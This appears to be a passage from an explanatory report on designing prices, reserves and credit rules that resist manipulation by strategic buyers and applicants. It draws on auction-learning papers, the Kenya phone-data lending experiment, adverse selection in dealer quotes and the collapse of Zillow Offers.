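| Penalized search, r = 240 | no useful guarantee | at least 848,600 | no useful guarantee |

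Over 1,000 rounds, slow descent with the standard β earns less than the trial-then-charge seller it is supposed to improve on. It fails almost completely against the patient buyer, who refuses every offer for four days and then buys at about 0.02 for the rest of the 1,000 days. Tuning β helps, but only if the seller has a good estimate of the buyer's patience. In simulations by Mohri and Muñoz Medina, penalized search lost much less than slow descent, even when the seller did not know the discount factor and set r to the logarithm of T.

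*Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) extends penalized search to several bidders with fixed values. In each round, the seller gives every bidder but one a reserve so high that buying even once would wipe out all possible later gains. At a discount factor of 0.95, a reserve of 20 times the highest possible value is enough. The seller prices to the remaining bidder as if it were the only buyer, moves on to the next, and gradually drops bidders who cannot have the highest value. Regret grows only as log log T, but the rule removes competition within each round and still works only if bidders are impatient.

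### Reserves set from other bidders' bids

A seller with two or more bidders can get honest bids even from bidders who do not discount the future. The earlier proof that this is impossible covered the case of a single buyer, who supplies all of the seller's data.

Competition isn't enough to stop buyers from steering a learned reserve price if they all face the same one. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2020) gives an example with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. One of them bids 0.378 whenever its value is between 0.378 and 0.667, and bids truthfully otherwise. This lowers the common reserve from 0.50 to 0.378 and raises that bidder's surplus by more than 30%. The seller loses over 40% of the revenue that the reserve had added.

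Their alternative gives each bidder a personal reserve:

1. For each bidder, collect the bids that all the *other* bidders made in the last W auctions.
2. Set that bidder's reserve to the price r that maximizes r × (share of those bids at or above r).
3. Run a lazy second-price auction with these reserves, so that only the highest bidder can win.

A bidder can't lower its own reserve by shading, because its bids aren't used to calculate it. It could raise its rivals' reserves by overbidding, but step 3 removes the reason to do so. In an eager auction, a bidder who bid 1 whenever its value exceeded 0.50 would push its rival's reserve up to 1, face no competition, and increase its surplus by 50%. Under step 3, if a reserve stops the rival from winning, the item goes unsold, so excluding the rival gains the bidder nothing.

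Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that truthful bidding is a best response for each bidder if the others are truthful. For a broad class of value distributions, revenue comes within a fraction ε of the best possible once W reaches a constant times log(1/ε)/ε², and they expect a few thousand auctions to be enough in practice. However, a bidder whose value is below its reserve loses nothing by making a careless low bid, which then distorts other bidders' reserves. They suggest setting all reserves to zero in a small, random share of auctions, so that any bid could affect the outcome.

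The rule sets reserves too low for bidders with high values and too high for bidders with low values, because it learns each bidder's reserve from the other bidders. The loss is small when bidders are similar. If one bidder's values run from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0.1 to 1.1, the seller loses 0.54% of the best attainable revenue. With a gap of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the seller loses 3.9%.

Personal reserves fail when there is only one bidder, because there are no other bids to learn from. They also depend on bidders acting separately. If two bidders with uniform values both halve their bids, each lowers the other's reserve to 0.25, and each bidder's surplus rises from 0.083 to 0.188. Such a pact is fragile, because either bidder could do better for a while by bidding truthfully while the other kept halving its bids.

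A bidder can avoid this problem by using a fake account. Suppose one of the two bidders opens a second account that bids 0.14 in every auction. Half of the bids that determine its real account's reserve are now 0.14, and the revenue-maximizing reserve falls from 0.50 to 0.14. The bidder's surplus rises by 89% to 0.158, while the seller's revenue falls from 0.417 to 0.349, not far above the 0.333 the seller would earn with no reserve. The fake account never wins, so it costs the bidder nothing. A seller should use personal reserves only if it can tell which accounts share an owner.

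### Noise that hides any single bid

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record in a database can affect what comes out of it. A randomized procedure A satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) in S] + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε of 0.01 and negligible δ, changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 1%. The technique was meant to protect people in the data, but it also limits how far one bid can move a price.

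*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) presents a pricing rule based on this idea. In each round, one buyer submits a sealed bid, and the sale goes through if the bid is at least the price.

1. Choose a spacing α and list the prices 0, α, 2α and so on up to 1.
2. For each price, keep a running total of what it would have earned from past bids, with random noise added.
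3. With probability α, post a price picked at random from the list. Otherwise, post the price with the highest noisy total.

Adding enough separate noise to every running total would swamp the data, because each bid appears in all later totals. Huang and colleagues instead store noisy sums over blocks of rounds. For example, the total for the first 14 rounds combines the sums for rounds 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Each bid enters only about log T blocks, so the totals need much less noise.

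The random prices in step 3 make lying costly. A buyer who bids below value misses a good purchase if the random price lands between the bid and the value, and one who bids above value may overpay. Any bid more than 2α from the true value costs the buyer at least α³/2 on average. The noise keeps the buyer's future gain from lying below that cost. If α is 0.10 and the discount factor is 0.95, the cost is 0.0005, and the proof sets ε to about 0.0000125. Every bid then stays within 0.20 of the buyer's value, which is close enough for the seller to learn a reasonable price.

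Privacy alone would not prove this, because a changed bid alters later prices, and buyers may bid differently in response. Huang and colleagues address this by treating everything after a bid, including the buyers' reactions, as further processing of the seller's noisy totals. This works only if buyers cannot see what happened in rounds they did not join, so publishing a full price history would break the guarantee.

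The average loss per round is of order α once the number of rounds exceeds roughly H/α⁴, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For α = 0.10 and a horizon H of 20, that is 200,000 rounds. The result also covers patient buyers if each takes part in only a small share of the rounds, with H replaced by the largest number of rounds for any one buyer. A buyer with 50 accounts counts as one buyer, with the rounds from all 50 combined. The version for several simultaneous bidders has much stricter requirements. With 100 bidders and α = 0.10, it requires about 10,000 copies of the item in every round, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

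### Learning from a secret sample of rounds

Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, get a similar effect without the noisy totals. Their Sparse Update Mechanism wraps around almost any standard no-regret learner:

1. Before each sale, secretly decide with probability ε to post a uniformly random price. Otherwise, use the learner's price.
2. Take the buyer's sealed bid, reveal the price, and sell if the bid is high enough.
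3. Secretly decide with a small probability ρ whether to show this round to the learner. If not, discard the bid.

A bid withheld from the learner can't affect later prices, and the buyer doesn't know which bids are withheld. If the random price is uniform between 0 and 1, a bid that differs from the true value by x costs the buyer x²/2 on average. Random prices occur with probability ε, so the expected cost is εx²/2. The expected future gain is at most 2ργ/(1 − γ). The seller picks ρ so that any sizeable lie costs the buyer more than it gains.

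The guarantee covers every *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no buyer can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Games often have several equilibria, so a proof that truthful bidding is one of them, like the proof for personal reserves, doesn't show that buyers will bid truthfully. Huh and Kandasamy show that no equilibrium can contain bids far from the true values, because a buyer who made such a bid would gain by bidding truthfully instead. The result holds even if values follow no fixed distribution and past prices are public, but bids and purchases must stay private, and the discount factor must have a known upper limit.

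The mechanism uses very little of its data. The proof sets ρ to (1 − γ)ε³/(2048γ), which for ε = 0.10 and a discount factor γ of 0.95 means learning from one round in 39 million. That constant is very cautious. If the seller only wants bids to stay within 0.10 of true values, the cost and gain described above are equal when ρ is about one in 76,000, so an exchange with ten million sales a day would learn from about 130 of them. The seller also keeps losing an amount of order ε per round for as long as it posts random prices.

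The full version is too slow to run. It sets a price by multiplying each feature in a description of the item or buyer by a weight and adding the results. It assumes that buyers cannot falsify these features. To find good weights, it compares a huge set of pricing rules, each built from up to 256/ε² past descriptions, or 25,600 when ε is 0.10. Its running time grows as (T/ε) to a power of order 1/ε². Huh and Kandasamy prove that, even with truthful buyers, no fast algorithm can learn the best such rule with low regret unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The features cause this difficulty, not the secret sampling. A seller choosing among 100 plain prices can use the same random prices and secret sample with an ordinary learner that runs in moments.

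### The trade-off between revenue and honest bids

Many exchanges have a few large, patient bidders, and the guarantees for impatient buyers or large markets do not apply to them. *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing* (Deng, Lahaie and colleagues, 2021) measures how much a seller facing such bidders weakens their incentive to bid truthfully for each unit of revenue it gains. In the paper's model, the seller uses no reserve in the first stage, then sets a second-stage reserve from the first-stage bids. The paper's incentive index equals 1 when a bidder has no incentive to scale its bids up or down slightly, and falls below 1 when the bidder gains by bidding below its value.

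For any policy under which the reserve scales in proportion to the bids, they prove that

index = 1 − (revenue from the reserve) / (value the bidder receives in the first stage).

If a bidder cuts every bid by 1%, its reserve also falls by 1%, so it saves 1% of what it pays because of the reserve. The incentive to shade is therefore proportional to the revenue from the reserve. Without a reserve, a lone bidder with a uniform value receives an average value of 0.50 per auction. The best reserve brings in 0.25, so the index is 1 − 0.25/0.50 = 0.50. A reserve at the 25th percentile of bids brings in 0.1875 and raises the index to 0.625. The index is also 0.625 with the best reserve and one truthful rival, because the rival's bids often set the price instead.

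Policies that do not scale in proportion can do better. Deng and colleagues pick the reserve at random from several points in the bid distribution, giving more weight to points that earn more. Shading changes these weights as well as the reserves, which can work against the bidder. On data from a major ad exchange, some of these policies had a clearly better trade-off than proportional ones. No single policy was best for all bid distributions, so a seller would have to test them on its own data. The index covers only small, uniform changes to bids, so a policy that scores well could still be open to a targeted lie like the buyer's seven refusals.

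### Bidders that are learning algorithms

All of these guarantees assume that bidders work out their best strategy. Bidding programs that learn by trial and error may not find it, and they can bid too low without trying to manipulate anyone.

*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues) studies two learning programs that bid against each other in repeated second-price auctions, where each bidder's value stays the same. The program with the higher value soon learns to bid above the other's value and wins every time. The losing program then gets nothing from any bid up to its full value, so it receives no feedback that would lead it to bid higher. If the winner learns at least as fast as the loser, the loser's average bid stays below its value however long the auctions continue. The winner pays the loser's bid, so the seller loses revenue. The paper cites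 earlier work in which this problem disappeared when values changed every round, because each program sometimes had the higher value.

A seller who learns from these bids will mistake buyers' slow learning for low demand. Personal reserves are also vulnerable, since the loser's low bids would determine the winner's reserve.

Aggarwal and colleagues again use randomness as the remedy. They change the auction slightly so that even a low bidder wins occasionally, setting the odds and payments so that bidding the true value is strictly best. The learning programs then converge to truthful bids. If the seller uses one auction rule throughout, its worst-case loss over T rounds grows as about T^(3/4). If it starts with a heavily randomized auction and later switches to an ordinary second-price auction, the loss grows only as about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, switching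 reduces this worst-case loss from about 32,000 to 1,000. The switching time must be fixed in advance, because bidders would have a reason to influence it if it depended on their bids.

### When to use a fixed price

Buyers cannot manipulate a price that never responds to them. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014), in an earlier paper also titled *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, prove that if the seller already knows the distribution of values, and it meets a standard regularity condition, a constant reserve earns as much as any reserve that changes over time. Learning helps only when the seller is uncertain about demand. In their examples, the seller doesn't know whether an item is of high or low value. A simple learning rule, which raises the reserve once, permanently, if any bid passes a preset threshold, earned up to 23% more than the best constant reserve.

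A moderately wrong fixed price often loses less revenue than a learning rule that buyers can steer. For a lone buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, a price of 0.40 or 0.60 instead of 0.50 costs the seller 4% of revenue, and a price of 0.30 or 0.70 costs 16%. The same buyer can cut a naive learner's revenue by half by halving its bids. The seller can set the fixed price from market research or from sales to customers who will not return, because the returning buyer cannot influence either.

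A fixed price should be the default for a lone, patient, returning buyer. The table gives a starting point for other markets. "Verified" means that the seller can link accounts with the same owner.

| Bidders per sale | Repeat contact and patience | Identities | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Buyers do not return | Verified | Ordinary no-regret learner |
| One | Same buyer, impatient, stable value | Verified | Penalized search, with a cautious estimate of patience |
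| One | Same buyer, impatient, changing value | Verified | Phased trials, each much longer than the buyer's horizon |
| One | Same buyer, patient | Either | Fixed price from outside data |
| One | Many buyers, each in a small share of rounds, any patience | Verified | Noisy totals with random prices, and no public price history |
| One | Several returning buyers, impatient | Verified | Secret sampling with random prices, on a short list of prices |
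| Two or more | Returning and patient, with similar values | Verified, no collusion | Personal reserves from others' bids, highest bidder only |
| Two or more | Learning programs with stable values | Verified | Randomized auction first, then second-price from a preset date |
| Any | Demand already well known | Either | Fixed price or reserve |
| Any | Returning buyers | Easily faked | Fixed price or reserve from data that bidders cannot influence |

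## Setting thresholds when applicants can change what is measured

The learning rules in the previous section protect a seller whose data are bids and purchases. Lenders, insurers and sellers who tailor prices to each customer also use descriptions of people, such as a credit score, a reported mileage or a record of phone use, and people can change those too. Patience matters less here because an applicant who raises a credit score gets the loan at once, whereas a buyer who shades a bid has to wait for a lower price. Even someone who applies only once therefore has a reason to raise their score.

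Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*. The setter commits to a rule, applicants find out what it rewards, and they change their data if approval is worth more to them than the change costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, credit early work by Hardt and colleagues (2016) with showing that finding a near-optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but that an efficient method exists for certain kinds of manipulation cost.

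### Who pays when the lender raises the cut-off

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 660, because it loses money on borrowers below that level. Approval is worth 10 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 0.5 in fees and effort. Applicants will therefore raise their score by up to 20 points to get approved, so everyone from 640 to 659 reaches 660 and gets a loan.

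The lender could respond by raising the cut-off by 20, to 680. Gaming then pays only for applicants whose true score is at least 660, so if everyone games, the lender approves exactly the people it originally wanted. However, applicants between 660 and 679, who used to be approved without spending anything, must now each spend between 0.5 (at 679) and 10 (at 660), and 10 is as much as the loan is worth.

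Some applicants can't or won't game the score. Suppose there are ten applicants at each score, and half of them are honest in this sense.

| Cut-off | Unqualified applicants approved | Qualified applicants refused | Gaming costs paid by the unqualified | Gaming costs paid by the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 100 | 0 | 525 | 0 |
| 670 | 50 | 50 | 387.5 | 137.5 |
| 680 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 525 |

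The lender makes 100 mistakes at each of these cut-offs, and applicants spend 525 on gaming. A lender that loses more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one will still prefer 680, which shifts the whole burden onto qualified applicants. Those who game their scores pay to get a loan they already deserved, and honest ones with scores between 660 and 679 are refused.

Gaming the score also costs some applicants less than others. An applicant who pays 0.25 per point can afford to add 40 points, so one with a true score of 640 can reach a cut-off of 680, while an honest applicant with 679 is rejected. Raising the cut-off to 700 would keep out the first applicant, but it would also reject honest applicants who score from 680 to 699.

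### Gaming and real improvement

Raising the cut-off makes sense only if the extra points don't reflect a lower risk of default. If an applicant gains 20 points by paying off debts, and this makes them more likely to repay, they are as safe as anyone else at 660. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the same work, give the example of a student who studies for an exam, which raises both score and knowledge. The paper's method does not cover such cases.

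A lender can use its repayment records to test whether a rise in applicants' scores reflects real improvement. It probably does if borrowers whose scores rose shortly before they applied default no more often than borrowers with steady scores at the same level. To run this test, the lender must approve some applicants it is unsure about and wait for the loans to run their course.

Gaming can make a lender's predictions more accurate, even when it doesn't make borrowers more reliable. If reliable borrowers find it easier to raise their scores than unreliable ones do, a raised score is some evidence of reliability.

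### Why retraining can settle on a poor rule

Many firms deal with manipulation by keeping the rule secret and refitting it regularly on new data. A small model shows what can go wrong. A lender sets each credit limit at a constant plus b times some measured behavior. The ideal limit equals the person's natural behavior x, which has a variance of 1. Changing the behavior by d costs a person d²/(2g), where g is their gaming ability, so they add bg to it. If g has a variance of 2 and is unrelated to x, and the lender sets the constant so that limits are right on average, the mean squared error is

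(1 − b)² + 2b⁴.

A lender who ignores gaming sets the weight at b = 1, which fits the original data perfectly but has an error of 2 once people respond. Giving everyone the same limit has an error of only 1. If the lender then refits the rule to the gamed data, ordinary regression gives a new weight of 1/(1 + 2b²), or 0.33. People now game less, so the behavior looks trustworthy again and the next refit gives 0.82. The next two weights are 0.43 and 0.73, and they eventually settle at 0.59, with an error of 0.41. If gaming ability had a variance above 4, the weights would never settle.

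The best weight is 0.50, with an error of 0.375, but a lender who retrains will move away from it. A regression on the data produced at 0.50 gives a weight of 0.67, because it treats people's current behavior as fixed. Once they respond to the new weight, the error rises to 0.51. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* describes the best rule in general as a flatter version of the one that retraining would eventually settle on. Keeping the flatter rule takes commitment, and the paper gives credit scoring as a case where a competitive market may settle on the steeper rule instead. A lender that adopts a flatter rule should therefore switch off any routine that automatically refits it by ordinary regression.

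The losses can be much larger with several behaviors. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule based on three behaviors. The most predictive one was also the easiest to fake, and half the people could game the rule ten times as easily as the rest. Ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 in use. Retraining then alternated between rules that relied heavily on the most predictive behavior and rules that gave it little weight. After 1,000 rounds, the error in use was still swinging between about 1,100 and 8,400, although the error on the training data never exceeded 2. A rule designed to account for gaming had an error of 7 both on the training data and in use.

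Pooling the data from all earlier rounds helps. In a similar simulation in the 2020 version, the error fell from 3,961 to 626 after one retraining, 8.4 after two and 2.1 after a hundred, close to the 1.9 of a rule that anticipated gaming from the start. A real lender, however, would first have to survive two rounds of large errors. Shrinking the weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, is less useful because it tends to drop weak predictors before easily faked ones. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows that such penalised regressions give biased predictions when people manipulate the inputs after training.

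### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren and colleagues ran a study with real people to test a rule that anticipates gaming. Their partner, the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones from public places. Each participant installed an app that recorded over 1,000 indicators of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. It imitated the apps of digital lenders, which compute credit scores from similar data. More than a quarter of Kenyan adults had a digital loan at the time.

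Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app inferred about them. Participants received 100 Kenyan shillings (about one US dollar) for each week of data, plus the earnings from a weekly challenge:

- In control weeks, nothing they did with their phones affected their pay. These weeks showed their natural behavior.
- In simple challenges, the app paid for one randomly chosen behavior at a random rate, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings.
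- In complex challenges, which came last, it paid up to 1,000 shillings if a prediction rule classified the person as, for example, a high earner.

The researchers used the simple challenges to estimate how hard each behavior is to manipulate, since people change a behavior more for a given reward when it is easier to change. They estimate that a reward of one US cent per action adds about 29 outgoing texts a week but only about two outgoing calls. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much call lengths vary, were harder to change than simple averages. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to manipulate their behavior as someone at the 10th, the same ratio as between the 20-point and 40-point applicants in the lending example.

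The researchers then fitted a *strategy-robust* rule. For a single behavior, with natural level x and manipulation cost c, it picks the constant a and the weight b that minimise the average of

(y − a − b(x + b/c))²,

where y is the payment the person ought to receive. Standard regression leaves out the b/c, which is how far people will shift the behavior once it earns them b per unit. Since nobody could know in advance who would game the most, the researchers averaged this error over many random draws of gaming ability. They compared the result with LASSO, a standard method that shrinks weights and drops weak predictors, and limited both rules to three behaviors so that participants could understand them.

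For income, the LASSO rule paid 0.63 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents per outgoing text. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents per outgoing call and deducted only 0.11 cents per outgoing text. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

In the complex challenges, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two rules and either kept the rule secret or showed them its weights and an earnings calculator. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared) in dollars per weekly payment, across all the traits tested.

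| | LASSO rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reward for manipulation | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule in use but secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule in use and disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Researchers' forecast for a disclosed rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Disclosing the LASSO rule raised its error by 23%. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than LASSO's. The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than that of a secret LASSO rule, so a lender that must publish its rule can avoid more than half of the added error by changing how it fits the rule.

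These gains are modest. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and the errors were about as large as the payments. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure was $0.19, which could easily be chance. The model also badly overestimated how much gaming would hurt the LASSO rule. Lenders should not assume their losses would be as small. Payments here rose smoothly with the predicted trait, whereas a loan cut-off gives people just below it a much stronger reason to game.

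A lender that can't run weeks of paid experiments could ask experts instead. In the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The respondents underestimated the costs of manipulation, but their estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. Rough estimates may be good enough. In the simulation with pooled data, doubling the assumed costs and ignoring the links between behaviors raised the robust rule's error from 1.9 to 10.8, still far below ordinary regression's 3,961.

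### Prices based on customer data

The same problem arises when an insurer sets a premium from the mileage a driver reports. Suppose every extra thousand miles a year adds 2 to what drivers will pay for cover, and the insurer charges 0.50 more for each extra 1 it thinks a driver will pay. Each extra thousand miles reported then adds 1 to the premium. If understating mileage by d thousand miles costs a driver the equivalent of d²/8 in effort and risk, the driver gains most by understating it by 4,000 miles, which lowers the premium by 4 at a cost of 2.

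The premium is then 4 too low on every policy, so the regret of a seller who takes reported features at face value grows in proportion to the number of sales, T. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a pricing policy that corrects for the manipulation and reduces regret to order √T, which no policy can improve on in that setting. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million sales falls from 1,000,000 to 1,000.

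An insurer that knows the cost of lying can work out that drivers understate their mileage by 4,000 miles and add those miles back. This has the same drawback as raising the loan cut-off. Drivers still spend 2 on the lie just to get the ordinary premium, and a driver who reports truthfully pays 4 too much.

Zou, Li and Zheng (2026), in *SALE*, reduce the cost of learning by separating features that the seller can verify, such as a claims history, from those that customers merely report. Their method works as follows:

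1. Divide time into episodes of doubling length, as in the Phased algorithm, and begin each with a trial stage.
2. In the trial stage, charge a random price from a range that depends only on the customer's verified features. The report can't affect this price, so the customer has no immediate reason to lie.
3. From the trial sales, estimate how each feature affects what customers will pay, and how much customers with the same features differ.
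4. For the rest of the episode, set prices from both kinds of feature, after adding back the estimated understatement.
5. Use the new estimates to narrow the price ranges for the next trial stage.

The seller sees only whether a customer bought, but can use random prices to estimate how much the customer values the product. If prices are drawn uniformly between 40 and 60 and a customer values the product at 55, they buy 75% of the time. Recording each sale as 60 and each refusal as 40 gives an average of 55, the true value. Narrower price ranges make these records less noisy and lose less revenue to prices that are far too high or too low.

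Ignoring logarithmic factors, SALE's regret grows as T^((2m+3)/(4m+1)), where m is at least 3 and measures the smoothness of the distribution of customers' unexplained differences. At m = 3, regret grows as about T^0.69, or roughly 14,000 over a million sales, and the exponent approaches 0.50 as m grows. This rate is worse than that of Liu and colleagues because SALE has to learn the distribution, which they assume is known. SALE can also handle many more features than their policy.

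In simulations of 819,000 sales, SALE's regret was 33–48% lower than that of an otherwise identical method that drew its trial prices from the full range. An older policy that took reports at face value did worst. In a test based on 208,084 real car-loan applications, SALE's regret was 22% lower than the full-range method's. The verified features in that test were real, but Zou and colleagues simulated the reported features, the lies and the customers' decisions to buy, so nobody has yet tested SALE against people who are trying to fool it.

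SALE needs repeat customers only when the seller doesn't know how much it costs customers to lie. In that case, the seller finds people who bought in both stages and compares their truthful reports from the trial with their later, manipulated ones. One term in the regret bound doubles when the rate of such matches halves. In simulations of 204,600 sales, the method still beat its full-range counterpart by 17% with an average of about four matched customers.

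A small number of matches can be enough because the model assumes that lying costs everyone the same, which was clearly not true in Kenya. Repeat customers are also a problem, because once the seller has matched a customer's records, it bases that customer's later prices on the report from the trial stage. A customer who expects to return therefore has a reason to lie in the trial too, but the model ignores this because it assumes customers consider only the current price. Until someone tests the method against customers who plan ahead, sellers should use it mainly where most customers buy once and the cost of lying is known from another source, such as audits.

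A limit on price differences can also weaken the incentive to lie. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) studies a seller who must keep two groups' prices close and buyers who misreport which group they belong to. If the prices can differ by at most 3, nobody will spend more than 3 on misreporting.

### Keeping the rule secret or publishing it

The Kenya results give some support to keeping rules secret. Both secret rules had lower errors than either disclosed one, largely because people guessed wrong about what the app rewarded. When people didn't know the rule, 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior were in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when they did. Björkegren and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Camacho and Conover, which found that manipulation in Colombia reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security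 budget after local officials learned the formula for welfare eligibility.

Secrecy can fail suddenly, which is the main argument against relying on it. Björkegren and colleagues retell a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent months studying a digital lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, worked out its rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. The lender's records would have looked normal until that day. Secrecy also favors applicants with the time and skill to run such experiments over honest applicants who want to know how to qualify. EU data protection law also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them.

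Sellers may lose less than they expect by disclosing that they use customers' social data to set prices. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models a seller who infers what a customer will pay from their friends' purchases. Customers who know this and value the product highly may avoid discussing it with like-minded friends. In the model, this barely reduces the seller's revenue, because the seller anticipates it and sometimes charges everyone the same price. The customers can end up worse off than if they had not tried to hide anything. Lin and colleagues advise sellers to disclose their use of such data, given the penalties for concealing it.

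A lender should fit its rule as if applicants will learn it, even if it doesn't plan to publish the exact weights. In Kenya this precaution added only $0.08 to the error when nobody had a reason to manipulate, and nothing when the rule was in use but secret. The lender can then safely tell applicants which real improvements count, such as paying off debts. If a factor predicts well only while applicants don't know about it, the lender should give it little weight and never let it decide an approval by itself.

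## Quoting prices to traders who know more or can move the quote

A dealer quotes two prices, one at which it will buy an item and a higher one at which it will sell. The gap between them, the *spread*, is its income. Dealers now use software to set these quotes for shares and have tried it for houses. Lenders and insurers lose money when customers change their data, but dealers can lose money to customers who falsify nothing, because some know more about the item than the dealer does and others have worked out how their own trades move the quote.

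### Break-even quotes when some traders know the value

In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed that better-informed traders force a dealer to charge a spread, even if the dealer is risk-neutral and makes no profit on average. A small version of their model shows why.

An asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chance. A share m of traders know which, and they buy if it is worth 100 and sell if it is worth 0. The others trade for reasons of their own, such as needing cash, and are equally likely to buy or sell. The dealer can't tell the two kinds of trader apart.

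If the asset is worth 100, all the informed traders and half of the others buy, so the next trader buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2. If it is worth 0, only half of the uninformed traders buy, and the probability is (1 − m)/2. The two values were equally likely at the start, so after a purchase the probability that the asset is worth 100 is (1 + m)/2. The dealer breaks even by charging the asset's average value given that somebody wants to buy it:

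selling price = 100 × (1 + m)/2 = 50(1 + m).

The same reasoning for a trader who wants to sell gives

buying price = 50(1 − m).

When one in five traders is informed (m = 0.2), the dealer sells at 60 and buys at 40. It earns 10 from each uninformed trader and loses 40 to each informed one, so the gains from four uninformed traders cancel the loss to one informed trader.

A dealer who quoted 50 as both the buying and selling price would have the asset's average value right, but would still lose 50 on every fifth trade and earn nothing on the other four, an average loss of 10 per trade. A price that is right on average loses money on the offers people accept, because whether they accept depends on what they know. This problem is called adverse selection, and a better estimate of the average doesn't fix it.

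Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Components of the bid/ask spread*, describe the wider spread as a way to recover from uninformed traders what the dealer loses to informed ones. This works only while the uninformed traders keep trading. Suppose all of them trade when the half-spread (the distance from 50 to either price) is zero, none trade when it is 50, and the share who trade falls evenly in between. The break-even half-spread then rises from 50m to 50m/(1 − m).

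| Informed share, m | Half-spread if nobody leaves | Half-spread if wide spreads drive people away | Uninformed traders who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 5.6 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 12.5 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 15 | 21.4 | 43% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 33.3 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 25 | none below 50 | 100% |

Once half the traders are informed, no spread can both cover the dealer's losses and attract customers, so the dealer has to stop quoting. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a threshold at which market making collapses in a more detailed model with learning programs. It also finds a range of conditions in which the outcome depends on history, so dealers who have left may stay away even after conditions improve somewhat.

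### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, faced adverse selection in the housing market, where every home is different. Its Zillow Offers business used an algorithm to make quick cash offers for homes, then renovated and resold the ones it bought. The industry calls such companies *iBuyers*.

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied iBuyers' purchases and sales up to 2018. The companies paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes and resold at about 5% more than they had paid. Sellers accepted the discount to skip a listing process that took about 90 days. An algorithm can easily miss a fine view or a neighbor's neglected house that the owner knows about. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, add that a fast offer leaves no time for a thorough inspection, so iBuyers rely on what sellers report.

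The iBuyers seem to have understood the danger. Even in cities where they were active, they bought nothing in the quarter of the housing stock that was hardest to price by formula. Among the homes they did buy, they earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price ones.

An iBuyer's losses depend on both the accuracy of its valuations and the share of sellers who are in a hurry. Suppose a company offers $400,000 for each home in a group that looks identical in the data, but half are worth $380,000 and half are worth $420,000. Sellers in a hurry accept the offer regardless of what their home is worth, while patient sellers accept only if their home is worth less than the offer. With the same valuations, the company loses about $2,200 per purchase if 80% of sellers are in a hurry and about $13,300 if only 20% are.

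Buchak and colleagues argue that this is roughly what happened in 2021. When they simulated a market in which ordinary listings sold in about 30 days, the iBuyer's market share fell almost to zero, and about 80% of the homes it had judged good were low quality. In June 2021, the typical listing found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Zillow bought more homes, although their model implies that iBuyers should have bought fewer.

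Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. In its results for that quarter, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. That is about $31,000 for each home it bought in the quarter, or 8% of its average sale price, which is more than the 5% return an iBuyer usually makes. On November 2, 2021, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. The segment containing Zillow Offers lost $539 million before tax in the first nine months of the year and another $342 million in the last three, according to later results from Zillow Group. Its full-year loss was therefore $881 million, compared with $320 million in 2020, as Grice reported for the trade publication RISMedia.

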